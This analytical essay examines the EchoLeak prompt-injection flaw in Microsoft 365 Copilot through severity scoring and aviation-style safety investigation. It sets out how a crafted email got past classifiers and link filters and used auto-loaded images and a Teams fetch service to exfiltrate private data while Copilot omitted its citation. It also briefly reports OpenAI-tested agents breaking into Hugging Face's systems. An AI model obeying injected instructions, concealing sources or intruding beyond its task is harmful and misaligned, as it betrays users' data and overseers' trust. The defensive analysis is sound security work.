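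But MITRE adds that a different class, which it does not name, might be needed if the main problem is that a product built its prompts from third-party sources it should not have trusted, "as may occur with indirect prompt injection". This applies directly to EchoLeak, for which an analyst could reasonably choose CWE-1427 because the model treated data as instructions, or reject it because the email should never have been in the same input as private files.

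Existing records offer some support for assigning EchoLeak to CWE-1427. GCVE's *CWE-1427* lists a flaw in GitLab, a platform for software developers, that let an attacker use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue. That record dates from February 2025, so EchoLeak would not have been the first data leak in the class. CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response center, counted only 29 flaws in the class in November 2026.

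CWE-1427 would be the most useful single label because someone looking for flaws like EchoLeak would find it there. Under CWE-74, EchoLeak is grouped with every other sort of injection, so anyone who counts prompt injection flaws by class will miss it. No single class covers the whole chain, but the record stores weakness classes as a list, so Microsoft could have entered more than one. Some of MITRE's examples combine classes, and one pairs CWE-1427 with CWE-918, in which an attacker gets a server to make requests on their behalf. The Teams service that passed on the data did something similar.

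### Labels that changed after publication

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) adds its own ratings to CVE records. These ratings come from the Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), a decision tree that ends in a recommended action instead of a score. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) describes the tree's four questions: whether anyone is exploiting the flaw, whether an attacker can automate the attack, whether the technical impact is "partial" or "total", and how much the affected system matters to an organization's mission and to the public.

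On 11 June 2025 CISA rated EchoLeak's technical impact "partial". By 14 June it had changed the rating to "total", which means total control of the software or total disclosure of its information. The new rating fits the wider account of what Copilot could leak better than it fits Ravia's narrower account, which suits "partial". CISA published no explanation with the change, so the reason can only be guessed at. It may have reconsidered after reading Aim's findings, which came out on the day of the first rating.

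CISA's entry for exploitation has stayed at "none", which SSVC defines as no evidence of attacks and no public demonstration of how to carry one out. This is hard to reconcile with the six pieces of attack code that CVEFeed counted on GitHub, unless none of them works.

Microsoft's CVSS ratings have the same problem. They include three optional temporal ratings, which describe circumstances that change over time. Microsoft rated the exploit code as "unproven" (0.91), the fix as official (0.95) and the report as confirmed (1). Multiplying the base score of 9.3 by these values gives 8.04, which rounds up to 8.1 and would make EchoLeak High. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025), a security company's page on another Copilot flaw, shows the same result for identical ratings. In November 2026, Microsoft's record still listed the exploit code as "unproven"; changing that to "proof-of-concept" would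 raise the score to 8.4.

The EPSS forecast does change, because its model runs daily. It was 0.37% in mid-July 2025 and 0.65% in exploitDog's copy from February 2026. By May it had reached 11.3%. On 16 November GCVE showed 7.2%, which was higher than the forecast for about 94% of flaws.

Koscinski and colleagues list exploit code and online mentions among the model's inputs, so new attack code could explain the rise. vuln.today recorded such code on 20 February 2026, between the low reading and the high one. But the recorded time matches an update to the NVD's entry to the minute, so that may only be when the tracker reread the entry. The fall after May could be due to a change of model. *EPSS V5 Is Here*, a post by Empirical Security, which helped create EPSS, announced a new model for 15 June with different calibration and better detection of exploit code, so readings from before and after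 that date are not directly comparable.

### What the scores can and cannot do

The best argument for severity scores is the number of flaws administrators have to sort through. Koscinski and colleagues report 29,004 new CVEs in 2024 and cite a survey of more than 600 security professionals, 63% of whom could not act on the large number of alerts they received. A common scale lets an administrator put the likely worst flaws first, whichever vendor made the product.

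CVSS also makes disagreements easy to locate. Microsoft and the NVD both published their ratings, so anyone can trace the gap between 9.3 and 7.5 to where an assistant's boundary lies and whether a manipulated answer counts as tampering. Such comparisons will become rarer. After annual submissions grew by 263% between 2020 and 2025, NIST, the US standards agency that runs the NVD, announced in April that it would no longer routinely score flaws already scored by the organization that issued the CVE number (NIST, 2026). For Microsoft's products that organization is Microsoft, so its score will often be the only one.

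It is less certain how well the scores sort flaws. Koscinski and colleagues applied CVSS, SSVC, EPSS and a fourth system to 600 Microsoft flaws and found very little agreement. CVSS did tend to give higher scores to flaws that attackers later used. EPSS did poorly as an early warning: fewer than 20% of the exploited flaws ever had an estimate above 50% before CISA listed them as exploited. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026) summarizes the study's explanation that the systems assess different things. INCIBE's *Measuring the severity of vulnerabilities* similarly notes that CVSS 3.1 measures severity, not risk. EchoLeak could therefore be a very severe flaw but pose almost no risk once Microsoft had repaired it.

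A vendor's severity label may also rest on something other than CVSS. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-53787* (2025) covers a flaw in Copilot's Business Chat that scored 7.5, from the same ratings the NVD gave EchoLeak, yet Microsoft labeled it Critical. EchoLeak might therefore still have fallen under Microsoft's policy of publishing critical cloud flaws even with a lower CVSS score.

CVSS covers almost nothing about causes. Four of its metrics describe what the attacker needs, three describe the damage, and scope describes how far the damage spreads. A faulty permission check that exposed the same data could have received the same ratings as EchoLeak, but would have needed a completely different repair. An engineer cannot learn from EchoLeak's score of 9.3 that a filter missed one form of link or that a permitted Microsoft service would contact outside servers. FIRST never offered CVSS as an explanation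 of causes, so this is a reason to publish something alongside the score rather than abandon it.

Several researchers have looked for severity scores that suit AI better. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026), a risk assessment of healthcare systems built on language models, notes that CVSS 3.1 cannot directly represent floods of prompts that run up costs or agents stuck in loops of tool use. These gaps matter little for EchoLeak, because CVSS has always been able to represent data theft.

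The most developed proposal is the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) from OWASP, a nonprofit that works on software security. It combines a CVSS 4.0 score with a second score for ten factors by which an AI agent might amplify a flaw. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) applied version 0.5 to 48 threats against a protocol that lets AI agents make payments. For attacks that researchers had only demonstrated, it averaged the two scores and multiplied the result by 0.97. Eight threats scored High.

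Averaging can lower a score as well as raise it. In one of the paper's calculations, a CVSS score of 8.9 became 6.3. OWASP's document includes a caveat about ordinal scales, which rank items without equal steps between ratings, so averaging them can mislead. Under the version 0.5 formula, a flaw that starts at 9.3 needs an agent score of about 9.2 to stay Critical. Copilot only answered a question in Aim's attack, so EchoLeak's agent score would probably be well below 9.2, giving it a lower rating than CVSS alone does. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, announced a newer version in March, and its formula may differ.

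## What a safety investigation report is

A safety investigation report mainly explains how a flaw came about, which severity scores leave out. The best-developed rules for writing one come from aviation. In 1951 the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, adopted them as Annex 13 to the treaty that governs international flight. The thirteenth edition, ICAO's *Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2024), has applied since November 2024.

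The sole purpose of an investigation under ICAO's Annex 13 is to prevent accidents and incidents, not to apportion blame or liability. A pilot who broke the rules can still face a court, and an airline can still lose a lawsuit, but those proceedings have to be separate from the investigation. If a pilot sets the wrong altitude because two dials look alike, a court might ask whether she should have noticed, while an investigator would want to know how many other cockpits have the same dials.

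Safety investigations can cover events that didn't end in a crash. ICAO calls an event with a high probability of an accident a "serious incident", and notes that the difference between an accident and a serious incident "lies only in the result". Countries must investigate serious incidents involving aircraft heavier than 2,250 kilograms.

### From facts to recommendations

ICAO's format for the final report has four parts: factual information, analysis, conclusions and safety recommendations.

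The factual part has nineteen headings, starting with the history of the flight and including weather, communications and flight recorders. One heading covers the organizations involved and their management, including their resources and policies, so the facts can cover much more than what happened in the cockpit. If the information for a heading is unavailable, the investigators have to say so there, which lets readers tell unavailable information from a question the investigators overlooked.

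In the analysis, investigators may use only information they have already set out as fact. This makes disagreements easier to locate. An airline that disputes a conclusion can show either that a fact is wrong or that the conclusion doesn't follow from the facts.

The conclusions list the findings and the causes or contributing factors. ICAO asks for the deeper, systemic causes as well as the immediate ones. The recommendations come last, with any changes organizations have already made. Countries may adapt the format to the event, so someone investigating a software flaw could drop the headings on weather and wreckage and keep the rest in the same order.

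### Findings, causes, contributing factors and root causes

An invented accident shows how these terms differ. An airliner lands on a wet runway, runs off the end and hits a concrete ditch, injuring several passengers. One of its brakes had worn past the permitted limit. A mechanic should have found the wear during an inspection the week before, but the airline had cut its night staff and nobody did the inspection.

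| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Something the investigators have established, whether or not it helped bring about the event | The captain held a valid license |
| Cause | An action, omission, event or condition that led to the event | The worn brake could not stop the plane in time |
| Contributing factor | Something whose absence would have made the event less likely or its consequences less severe | The runway was wet, and there was a ditch at the end of it |
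| Root cause | An underlying cause that could lead to more such events if nobody corrects it | The airline cut its night staff without checking which inspections it could no longer do |

ICAO defines causes and contributing factors, and the table shortens its wording. The rows for findings and root causes follow common usage.

A finding can be worth recording even if it describes something that had no effect on the event. For example, a finding that the captain held a valid license rules out an unqualified pilot as an explanation.

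Investigators identify a contributing factor by considering what would have happened without it. Without the ditch, the plane would still have left the runway, but fewer passengers would have been injured. The worn brake passes the same test, so a cause usually counts as a contributing factor too. ICAO lets countries use either term or both in their conclusions, and states that neither implies fault.

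The pilots' federation IFALPA wants to remove the word "cause" from Annex 13 and from final reports because it considers the word likely to oversimplify. This concern is reasonable, because if investigators write that a worn brake caused a runway overrun, an airline with good brakes may decide it has nothing to learn, even if it has cut its night staff just as the airline in the accident did. A working paper for a 2008 ICAO meeting proposed the milder change of adding contributing factors to the conclusions alongside causes, and ICAO later adopted it.

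Another problem with the term "root cause" is that someone has to decide where the chain of causes ends. The airline cut its night staff, but perhaps it did so because fares had fallen, and perhaps the regulator had approved the new schedule. An engineer might stop at the missed inspections, while an economist might trace the chain back to the fares. The term is still useful as a reminder not to stop too early, since replacing the brake would leave the other inspections undone.

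### What investigators need

The format is of little use if investigators cannot get the evidence. ICAO therefore requires each country to have an investigation authority independent of its aviation regulators and anyone else who could interfere. A regulator may have approved the design that failed, which would give it a reason to favor some conclusions.

Countries must also give investigators unrestricted access to the available evidence. The lead investigator controls the wreckage and the flight recorders, and investigators take statements from witnesses where they can. An airline therefore cannot withhold maintenance records that make it look bad. *Accident Investigators Are the Guardians of Public Safety*, an article in the journal *Air and Space Law*, credits investigators' independence, combined with the rule against apportioning blame, with giving them the opportunity to review crucial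 evidence.

Investigators need people to talk as well as access to documents. A mechanic who skipped an inspection has little reason to admit it if a prosecutor can read her statement. ICAO therefore restricts the use of certain records outside an investigation. These include cockpit voice recordings, witness statements, investigators' opinions and drafts of the final report. Investigators also may not disclose the names of the people involved.

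An authority chosen by the country can still release a protected record if it decides that the benefit outweighs the likely harm to current and future investigations. Requests should go to the original source where possible, so a prosecutor can still ask the airline for its own maintenance files. Injured passengers may be unable to use in court the most useful account of what went wrong. ICAO justifies this by arguing that witnesses would otherwise stop giving such accounts, which would make later flights less safe.

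Before publication, the investigators send a draft to the countries involved, which usually have thirty days to comment. The investigators then either amend the report or, if the commenting country prefers, attach its comments. ICAO recommends letting the airline and the manufacturer comment too. The final report should be public within twelve months if possible. If it takes longer, the investigators have to publish a progress statement on each anniversary of the event.

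ICAO requires a country that receives a safety recommendation to reply within ninety days, describing what it has done or is considering, or giving its reasons for doing nothing. The country that made the recommendation must keep a record of the reply. The rule applies to countries, so a company would have to reply only if national law required it.

Annex 13 covers only aircraft. People investigating software have had to rely on national law or on the consent of the companies involved.

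### The Dutch study of the Citrix flaw

On 17 December 2019 the software company Citrix announced a flaw in a product that organizations use for remote access to their systems. Its notice advised customers to apply a temporary measure to reduce the risk. That advice was enough for an administrator who read it that day and followed it.

Attackers had entered some systems before thousands of Citrix's customers could learn of the danger and apply the measure, according to the Dutch Safety Board's *Fundamental intervention is needed to ensure Dutch digital safety and security*, a summary of its investigation. A timeline by DIVD (2020), a group of Dutch volunteers who look for vulnerable systems and warn their owners, shows that attack code was public by 11 January. A Dutch hotline for such warnings began work on the case two days later, almost four weeks after Citrix's notice.

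The Dutch Safety Board, which also investigates the country's air accidents, published its report on the Citrix flaw, *Vulnerable through Software*, in December 2021. The investigators reconstructed what had happened and then analyzed it, much as they would for a crash. They looked beyond one company to the government's warning system and the position of software buyers. The report also describes the volunteers' work on flaws in SolarWinds, Microsoft Exchange and Kaseya software (van 't Hof, 2021, *DIVD in report Dutch Safety Board*). Comparing several events helps investigators distinguish one manufacturer's mistake from a problem that many manufacturers share.

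One of the main findings was that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a government agency, directly alerted the national government and operators of vital services but not other organizations, because it believed it had no legal mandate to do so. The board's chairman, Jeroen Dijsselbloem, concluded that the country had no national structure for warning all potential victims in time (HSD Foundation, *Fundamental Intervention Necessary for Dutch Digital Safety*, 2021). Citrix could not have put this finding in its notice, because the gap was in the government's arrangements and became visible only as the attacks spread.

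The board held manufacturers primarily responsible for secure software. It criticized them for flooding customers with updates that fix individual flaws without providing structural solutions. Buyers had no independent information about a product's security and often lacked the expertise or bargaining power to demand something better.

Several recommendations followed from these findings:

- The European Union should set quality requirements for software.
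- Public bodies and businesses should work together to gain more influence over manufacturers.
- The government should put one official and a central service in charge of overseeing digital security within government, on the model of the laws on public spending.
- Larger companies and organizations should be legally accountable for how they manage digital security.

The board also argued that the government should be able to warn every potential victim quickly and directly. These proposals were aimed at people who could change what happens after the next flaw, though none of them would have helped an administrator protect a Citrix server in December 2019.

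BSA (2022), a trade association for companies that make business software, replied for the software industry in a letter dated 16 June 2022, six months after the report came out. It supported the investigation's overall aim of improving digital security, but noted that Citrix, whose product had failed, had not been a member during either the incidents or the investigation. BSA was therefore not answering for Citrix. An aviation investigator can send a recommendation about an aircraft to the country responsible for its manufacturer. A recommendation to "software manufacturers" as a group has no equivalent recipient, and a trade association can support its aim without committing any company to a change.

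Another Citrix flaw took systems at the Dutch public prosecution service offline in July 2025. According to DutchNews.nl (2025), the NCSC had issued warnings in June and early July, and the justice ministry said the service had installed the recommended updates. The updates did not completely remove the flaw. This fits the board's concern about manufacturers better than its concern about warnings. But it is only one case, and the NCSC might have warned the prosecution service under the old arrangements too, because the service is a public body.

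### The US review of the Exchange Online intrusion

In May and June 2023, a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 read email belonging to 22 organizations and more than 500 people. Several investigators linked the group to the Chinese government. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China, and the group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. These details come from the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024).

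Microsoft's email service accepts digital passes, called tokens, as proof that someone has logged in. Microsoft signs each token with a secret key, and the service checks the signature. Storm-0558 had obtained one of these keys, so it could make its own tokens. The key dated from 2016 and was for consumer accounts, but a flaw in the checking software let tokens signed with it open business and government mailboxes too.

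Microsoft told the public about the intrusion in a series of blog posts. The board's review adds information that readers of the posts did not have at the time.

| Date | Microsoft's notice | What the review adds |
|---|---|---|
| 11 July 2023 | Storm-0558 had forged tokens with a consumer key, and Microsoft had notified affected customers | Microsoft named the Commerce Department as a victim without warning it first |
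| 14 July 2023 | Technical details, the scale of the intrusion and ways of detecting the attackers | Outside researchers found gaps and inconsistencies in Microsoft's public accounts |
| 6 September 2023 | The attackers had most probably taken the key from a "crash dump", a snapshot saved when a system failed in 2021 | Microsoft had never found a crash dump that contained the key |
| 12 March 2024 | A correction acknowledging that it had found no such crash dump | Microsoft had admitted the error to the board in November 2023 |

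Microsoft wrote in its September post that the technical investigation had concluded, but it was still working through 46 hypotheses about how the key had been stolen. It told the board that the errors in the post were "not material". The board disagreed, because a customer who believed that Microsoft had found and fixed the flaw would assess her risk differently from one who knew that nobody had found it. On this point the review is more useful than the company's own notices, since Microsoft corrected the post only after the board had asked about it repeatedly.

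#### What the board found

The board spoke with 20 organizations, including Microsoft, victims of the intrusion, government agencies and competing cloud companies. It used their evidence to trace the intrusion to decisions made years earlier. Microsoft had once replaced its consumer keys by hand, but it stopped in 2021 after the process was linked to a major outage. It had not finished an automatic replacement system and had no alarm for keys that were too old. The board wrote that the 2016 key would not have been valid in 2023 if Microsoft had kept replacing keys by hand, finished the automatic system or set up an alarm. ICAO uses the same test for a contributing factor.

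The board concluded that Microsoft's security culture "was inadequate". It cited the decisions about keys, the late correction, and the fact that a customer, the State Department, had discovered the intrusion. It also found that other cloud companies had controls that Microsoft lacked. Google, for example, records many of its tokens in a database when it issues them, so it can recognize a token it did not issue.

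The comparison with other companies is strong evidence that better controls were feasible, but weaker evidence that the competitors were safer overall, because Google, Amazon and Oracle described their own practices to the board and had an incentive to describe them favorably. The decisions about keys support the finding on culture more directly. Inferring a company's whole culture from several bad decisions still takes judgment, though, and the board acknowledged that any one of the failings might be understandable on its own.

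The board made 25 recommendations and addressed many of them to particular organizations. It wanted Microsoft's chief executive and directors to publish a plan for security reforms with specific deadlines. It also suggested that Microsoft consider giving security work priority over new features until security had substantially improved. The board said cloud companies should give customers security logs at no extra charge, because the State Department had found the intrusion in a log available only with a more expensive license.

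Recommendation 17 helps explain why the EchoLeak advisory exists. The board called on cloud companies to issue CVE entries for all their vulnerabilities, including those that require no action from customers. Twelve weeks after the review, Microsoft committed to issuing them, but only for critical flaws. The timing suggests that the review influenced this decision.

#### The limits of the review

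Neither the board nor Microsoft established how Storm-0558 had obtained the key. Greater legal powers might not have helped the board, because Microsoft lacked the logs that would have shown the theft. The board therefore recommended that cloud companies keep logs of access to their keys for at least two years after a key expires.

Participation was voluntary. The board thanked Microsoft for its full cooperation, but when asked how it was deciding whether to correct the September post, Microsoft declined to answer, saying that answering would disclose privileged communications with its lawyers. Readers also have limited means of checking the report, because many of its footnotes read only "Anonymized" or refer to private meetings.

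The board was less independent than an aviation authority is supposed to be. Its chair was a senior official at the Department of Homeland Security, which had set the board up. The FBI, the National Security Agency and CISA had all helped respond to the intrusion, and each gave evidence to the board and had an official on it. These ties gave the board expertise and good access to the government, but made it a less convincing judge of the government's own performance. Most of the report's criticism concerns Microsoft.

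The Cyber Safety Review Board's review of the Microsoft intrusion also came closer to assigning blame than Annex 13 would allow. CISA's *Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB)* describes the board as an advisory body that focuses on learning and sharing lessons, but the review opens by stating that the intrusion "should never have happened". Infosecurity Magazine's *Cyber Safety Review Board Report Slams Microsoft Security Failures* reported that Microsoft had been "blamed", and the Shostack + Friends Blog's *CSRB Report on Microsoft* called the report a "well-earned rebuke".

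A rebuke may have been useful because the board had no power to make Microsoft change anything, and public embarrassment was one of the few kinds of pressure available to it. Joyce (2024), who had represented the National Security Agency on the board, wrote in *Cyber Safety Review Board* a few days after the report was published that he had seen significant effort by Microsoft to improve its security. But Microsoft had announced its Secure Future Initiative in November 2023, before the review was finished, so the report did not start that work.

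If a report assigns blame, the next company may decline to take part. An aviation authority can obtain evidence from an airline that resents its last report, but a board that depends on volunteers may not be able to, so it has more reason to avoid blame. The board could have described the decisions about keys and recommended the same changes without calling the company's errors "avoidable".

In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security ended the memberships of all its advisory committees, including the board's, while the board was examining Salt Typhoon, a series of intrusions into US telecommunications companies. Whatever the department's reasons were, ICAO requires investigators to be independent to protect them from this kind of interference.

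### Outside reviewers at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two reports on the incident followed in August. OpenAI wrote one, and Hjalmar Wijk, Ajeya Cotra and Ryan Greenblatt wrote the other, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization.

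The three reviewers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. They had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI had first planned a two-day visit, but it invited the reviewers back twice after they raised questions about the data and noted that it was incomplete. On the last visit, OpenAI gave them a fuller set. METR took no payment for the work but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, a benefit the reviewers valued at roughly $400,000.

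OpenAI set the scope, which covered events from 26 June to 13 July and seven specific questions. It excluded earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, the company's internal investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat. OpenAI could also remove any nonpublic information from the report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. The reviewers stated that, except where they noted it, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

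This right to remove material differs greatly from the aviation model. Under Annex 13, a manufacturer can comment on a draft but cannot delete evidence from it. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, a copy of the report on the forum LessWrong, criticized OpenAI for its "extremely restrictive terms". The commenter asked for access and editorial independence like that of the US National Transportation Safety Board, and for laws requiring companies to submit to investigations of serious incidents.

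Wijk and colleagues were more favorable and called the exercise an excellent precedent. They wrote that they had been aware of the risk of discouraging AI companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this had affected some of their judgments while drafting and editing, but they stood by their conclusions. The admission is useful because readers would find this bias hard to detect in the finished text. Any reviewer who needs a company's permission to return is likely to feel similar pressure.

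A small part of the agents' communication was missing from the reviewers' data. The reviewers had too much material to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they described as often unreliable. They did not know why so many of the agents in the incident had stopped early on 12 July. They also had not seen OpenAI's report before it came out and did not check its claims, so the two documents confirm each other less than their appearing together might suggest.

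The reviewers asked what the agents had done and how they had reasoned about it. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks a full investigation should also try to trace the behavior to particular training runs and assess whether the developer's planned changes would address the causes. METR estimated that this could take weeks or months.

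## Contributing factors and design decisions

After establishing the steps of the attack and the controls that failed, an investigator would look for the design decisions that made the leak possible. A design decision is a choice about how a product works that someone made before the leak and could have made differently. A sensible decision can still contribute to a leak, just as a ditch that an airport dug near a runway for a good reason can still contribute to an accident.

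Six decisions stand out in Aim Labs' account. Microsoft has said little in public about why it made them, so the statements about them below are labelled by the evidence for each. "Documented" means someone with direct knowledge has published the fact, usually Aim for its test results or Microsoft for how its products work. "Inferred" means the statement is a reasonable conclusion from published facts. "Unknown" means public evidence doesn't settle the matter.

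### The six decisions

#### Outside email and private files share one input

Copilot placed text from outsiders' emails in the same model input as the employee's own files and chats (documented). The likely reason is that office work uses both (inferred). An employee preparing to meet a supplier needs the supplier's latest email and her company's budget, and an assistant that could read only one of them would be much less useful.

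Microsoft could have had Copilot ignore email from outside the company unless the user asked for it. Reddy and Gujral suggest a version of this in which the program sorts content by how much the company trusts it and builds each answer from a single level of trust. The employee would then have to ask about the email and the budget separately and combine the answers herself (inferred).

Microsoft has since built a setting that keeps outside email out of Copilot altogether, and the drawbacks are documented. The company announced the setting to administrators in *DLP to restrict processing external emails in M365 Copilot and Copilot Chat* (2026). DLP stands for data loss prevention, a set of rules a company uses to control where its data goes. Office 365 IT Pros' *DLP Prevents Microsoft 365 Copilot from Processing External Email* (2026) describes a test in which a message from Google about payments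 stayed in the inbox, but Copilot could no longer find it. The setting also hides old messages from Copilot, so a user can get different answers to the same question before and after the change.

Copilot treats a message as external if the sender's domain is not on the company's own list. A message from a sister company therefore counts as external even if the two companies have set up a trusted connection through Microsoft's software. Office 365 IT Pros suggests that companies unwilling to lose so much information could apply the setting only to likely targets, such as executives.

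A check on the sender's domain can also miss outside content. If an employee forwarded an outsider's email to a colleague, the new message would have an internal sender, and Copilot could probably use it (inferred). It is unknown whether Microsoft considered any such setting before Aim's discovery.

#### A classifier is the first barrier

Microsoft relied on classifiers to keep malicious instructions from reaching Copilot's model (documented). It could not guarantee this, because detecting every injection is, in Microsoft's words, "still an open research challenge". Classifiers also have the advantage of running in the background without requiring any action from the user (inferred).

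Classifiers learn from examples, and Ravia writes that good collections of real prompt injections are scarce. Injections can also be about any subject and in any tone or language.

A stricter classifier might have caught Aim's email, but would also have raised more false alarms (inferred). Many legitimate senders ask recipients to gather figures and keep them confidential. Microsoft accepted a similar risk of false alarms with the Defender email filter it announced in 2026, which quarantines suspected injections. Microsoft's *Prompt injection protection for email* advises administrators to report false positives and make exceptions where needed.

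Another option was Spotlighting, a Microsoft technique that marks outside text so that the model can tell it from the user's request. The program can put random markers before and after the text, insert a special character throughout it, or encode all of it in a form the model can decode. It then tells the model not to follow instructions in the marked text. Microsoft classes Spotlighting as a probabilistic defense, which makes an attack less likely to succeed but doesn't rule it out. Spotlighting can also affect how well the model does the user's task. Microsoft says it uses the technique internally, but it is unknown whether Copilot used it in January 2025.

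#### The link filter covers only some forms of link

Copilot's filter removed outside links written in the usual way but missed those written in another valid form (documented). Willison thinks Microsoft forgot the less familiar form, which is plausible (inferred). If so, the design decision behind the oversight was to search the text of an answer for known patterns (inferred). This approach works only if engineers think of every pattern a browser will accept.

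Microsoft could have converted each answer into a finished page and then checked every address the browser would contact. Reddy and Gujral instead propose that the program keep a small set of approved formatting and drop everything else. Users would lose some formatting and perhaps a few harmless links, which is probably the smallest drawback of any alternative to the six decisions (inferred). How much work this would have been for Microsoft is unknown.

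Microsoft wrote in July 2025 that when someone reports a flaw, it also looks for variants. Its example was the earlier image leak that Johann Rehberger reported. EchoLeak used the same technique in another form, so the search had missed at least one variant (inferred).

#### Answers load images automatically

The browser requested any image in an answer without waiting for the user (documented). Web pages normally work this way, and people expect charts and photos to appear immediately (inferred). The list of permitted image sources that Ravia published includes servers for Bing, LinkedIn and Microsoft's Designer app, so Copilot probably had ordinary reasons to show images from several products (inferred).

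The alternative is to show an empty box and load the image only if the user clicks on it. Many email programs already do this with images from outside senders. Copilot users would have to make an extra click for every image, and people who got used to clicking would sometimes click on a malicious one (inferred).

Reddy and Gujral also list a "signed media proxy", a server that fetches images only from addresses with a valid, recent signature. An address the model wrote on an outsider's instructions would lack such a signature. Images would still load automatically for users, but only from approved sources (inferred).

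#### The permitted sites include one that fetches outside addresses

The browser's list of permitted sites covered Teams, including a service that would fetch an outside address on request (documented). Many entries, including the one for Teams, used a wildcard, which permits every server under a given name (documented). Wildcards let Microsoft add servers without updating the list each time, and a missing entry would leave users with broken images (inferred). It is unknown whether the people who wrote the list knew what the Teams service could do.

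Willison and Ravia differ on how the service worked. Willison calls it an "open redirect", which would mean that Teams redirected the browser to the outsider's server. Ravia describes Teams contacting that server itself. Ravia's account is better evidence because his team ran the attack. The difference affects the repair because a browser can check an address it is redirected to but cannot control a request that Teams makes.

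Microsoft could have listed individual servers, as Reddy and Gujral recommend, but this would have meant more maintenance and occasional broken images. It could also have restricted what the Teams service would fetch. Reddy and Gujral describe it as a preview service, so it probably supplied the link previews in chats, and Teams users would have lost some of them (inferred). Refusing only requests from Copilot's page would not have affected Teams users, but it is unknown whether the service could recognize such requests.

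#### The assistant can leave out its source

One instruction in the email was enough to stop Copilot from citing the email (documented). The model therefore had at least some influence over which sources the user saw (inferred). There was a good reason to give the model this influence, since Copilot may retrieve more material than an answer needs and the model is well placed to pick out which material supported it (inferred).

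Alternatively, a separate program could list everything in the model's input, regardless of what the model writes. The lists would be longer and would include some items that had no effect on the answer (inferred).

Parts of this alternative already exist. According to Microsoft's documentation for administrators, a file can appear among the citations even when a company's rules prevent Copilot from using its content. This suggests that citations do not depend entirely on what the model has read. When an injection comes from a SharePoint file, Microsoft Defender records the malicious file for security staff. But it does so only if it detects the injection, and Copilot's classifiers missed Aim's email.

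### Could an administrator have prevented the leak?

Microsoft made the six decisions, but customers also configure Copilot. Ravia writes that, to the best of Aim's knowledge, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack. He later repeats the claim without the qualification. If he is right, an investigator has no reason to list customers' settings among the causes of the leak.

Microsoft's documentation largely supports him. The closest thing to a defense in early 2025 was a data loss prevention rule for Copilot, which an undated Microsoft page describes while it was still in preview. The rule did not apply to email. It covered only files in SharePoint and OneDrive, Microsoft's file storage service, that had a sensitivity label such as "Highly Confidential".

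On 5 June 2025 Microsoft (2025) announced that the rules would soon cover labeled emails, starting with a preview that month. By then it had probably finished fixing EchoLeak. The extension would have been a poor defense anyway, because an email from a stranger would not normally carry the recipient company's labels (inferred).

The setting that excludes outside email reached preview only in June 2026. In a November update to its notice, Microsoft moved general availability from January to June 2027. The setting is off by default, so most companies' Copilots will keep reading outside email unless an administrator turns it on (inferred). Reddy and Gujral wrote in 2025 that Microsoft's patches had "reportedly" added options to restrict the use of outside communications. They may have meant the rules for labeled emails, since Microsoft announced the outside-email setting as a new control in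 May 2026.

Some settings could still have reduced the damage. A company with access to the preview could have labeled its most sensitive files and kept their contents out of Copilot's input, and therefore out of the leak (inferred). Microsoft's security page for Copilot also explains how to limit which internal websites Copilot can search. These measures would have left the employee's other emails and chats exposed.

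This may explain Adir Gruss's remark about Copilot's default configuration, which seems to conflict with Ravia's claim. Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* reports Gruss as saying that the default made most organizations more susceptible, which implies that some other configuration would have been safer. If he meant limits on what Copilot could read, both claims can be true, because an administrator could have reduced what an attacker took but not stopped the attack.

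### The "but for" test

Under the "but for" test, a strict version of the test for a contributing factor, a factor counts only if the event would not have happened at all without it. The reasoning in the rest of this analysis is graded as inferred unless another grade is given.

| Decision | Would the zero-click leak have happened without it? |
|---|---|
| Shared input for outside email and private files | No |
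| Reliance on a classifier that missed the email | No, if a stronger barrier had stopped the email |
| A link filter with a gap | No |
| Automatic loading of images | No, but a leak that needed a click was still possible |
| A permitted service that fetches outside addresses | No, unless the attacker found another such service |
| Citations that the model can leave out | Yes |

The test does distinguish the missing citation from the other factors. The data would have leaked even if Copilot had cited the email, but the employee might then have noticed something odd and reported it. The missing citation therefore affected how long an attack could go undetected more than whether it worked.

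For the other five decisions the answer is always "no", and the test cannot rank them. This happens whenever barriers stand in a row. Suppose that an attack has to pass four barriers, that its chances of passing them are *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, and that each barrier works independently of the others. The chance of a leak is then

*a* × *b* × *c* × *d*

If any one of these numbers is changed to zero, the product is zero. A barrier that normally stops 99% of attacks therefore gets the same result as one that stops only 10%, because the leak needed both to fail.

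Assuming that the barriers are independent also overstates the protection they provide. If four independent barriers each stopped 90% of attacks, only one attack in 10,000 would get through. But one team designed the EchoLeak email to pass every barrier, and Ravia describes how the researchers looked for a way around each obstacle they met. They could keep trying until they succeeded, and a real attacker could have done the same.

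The answers also depend on which attack the investigator considers. Ravia reports that Aim disclosed several versions of the attack to Microsoft and found further vulnerabilities beyond the three in the main version (documented). The leak Aim demonstrated needed the Teams service, but a different leak might not have. If Microsoft had removed only that service from the list, an attacker could have looked for another.

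### What the failures had in common

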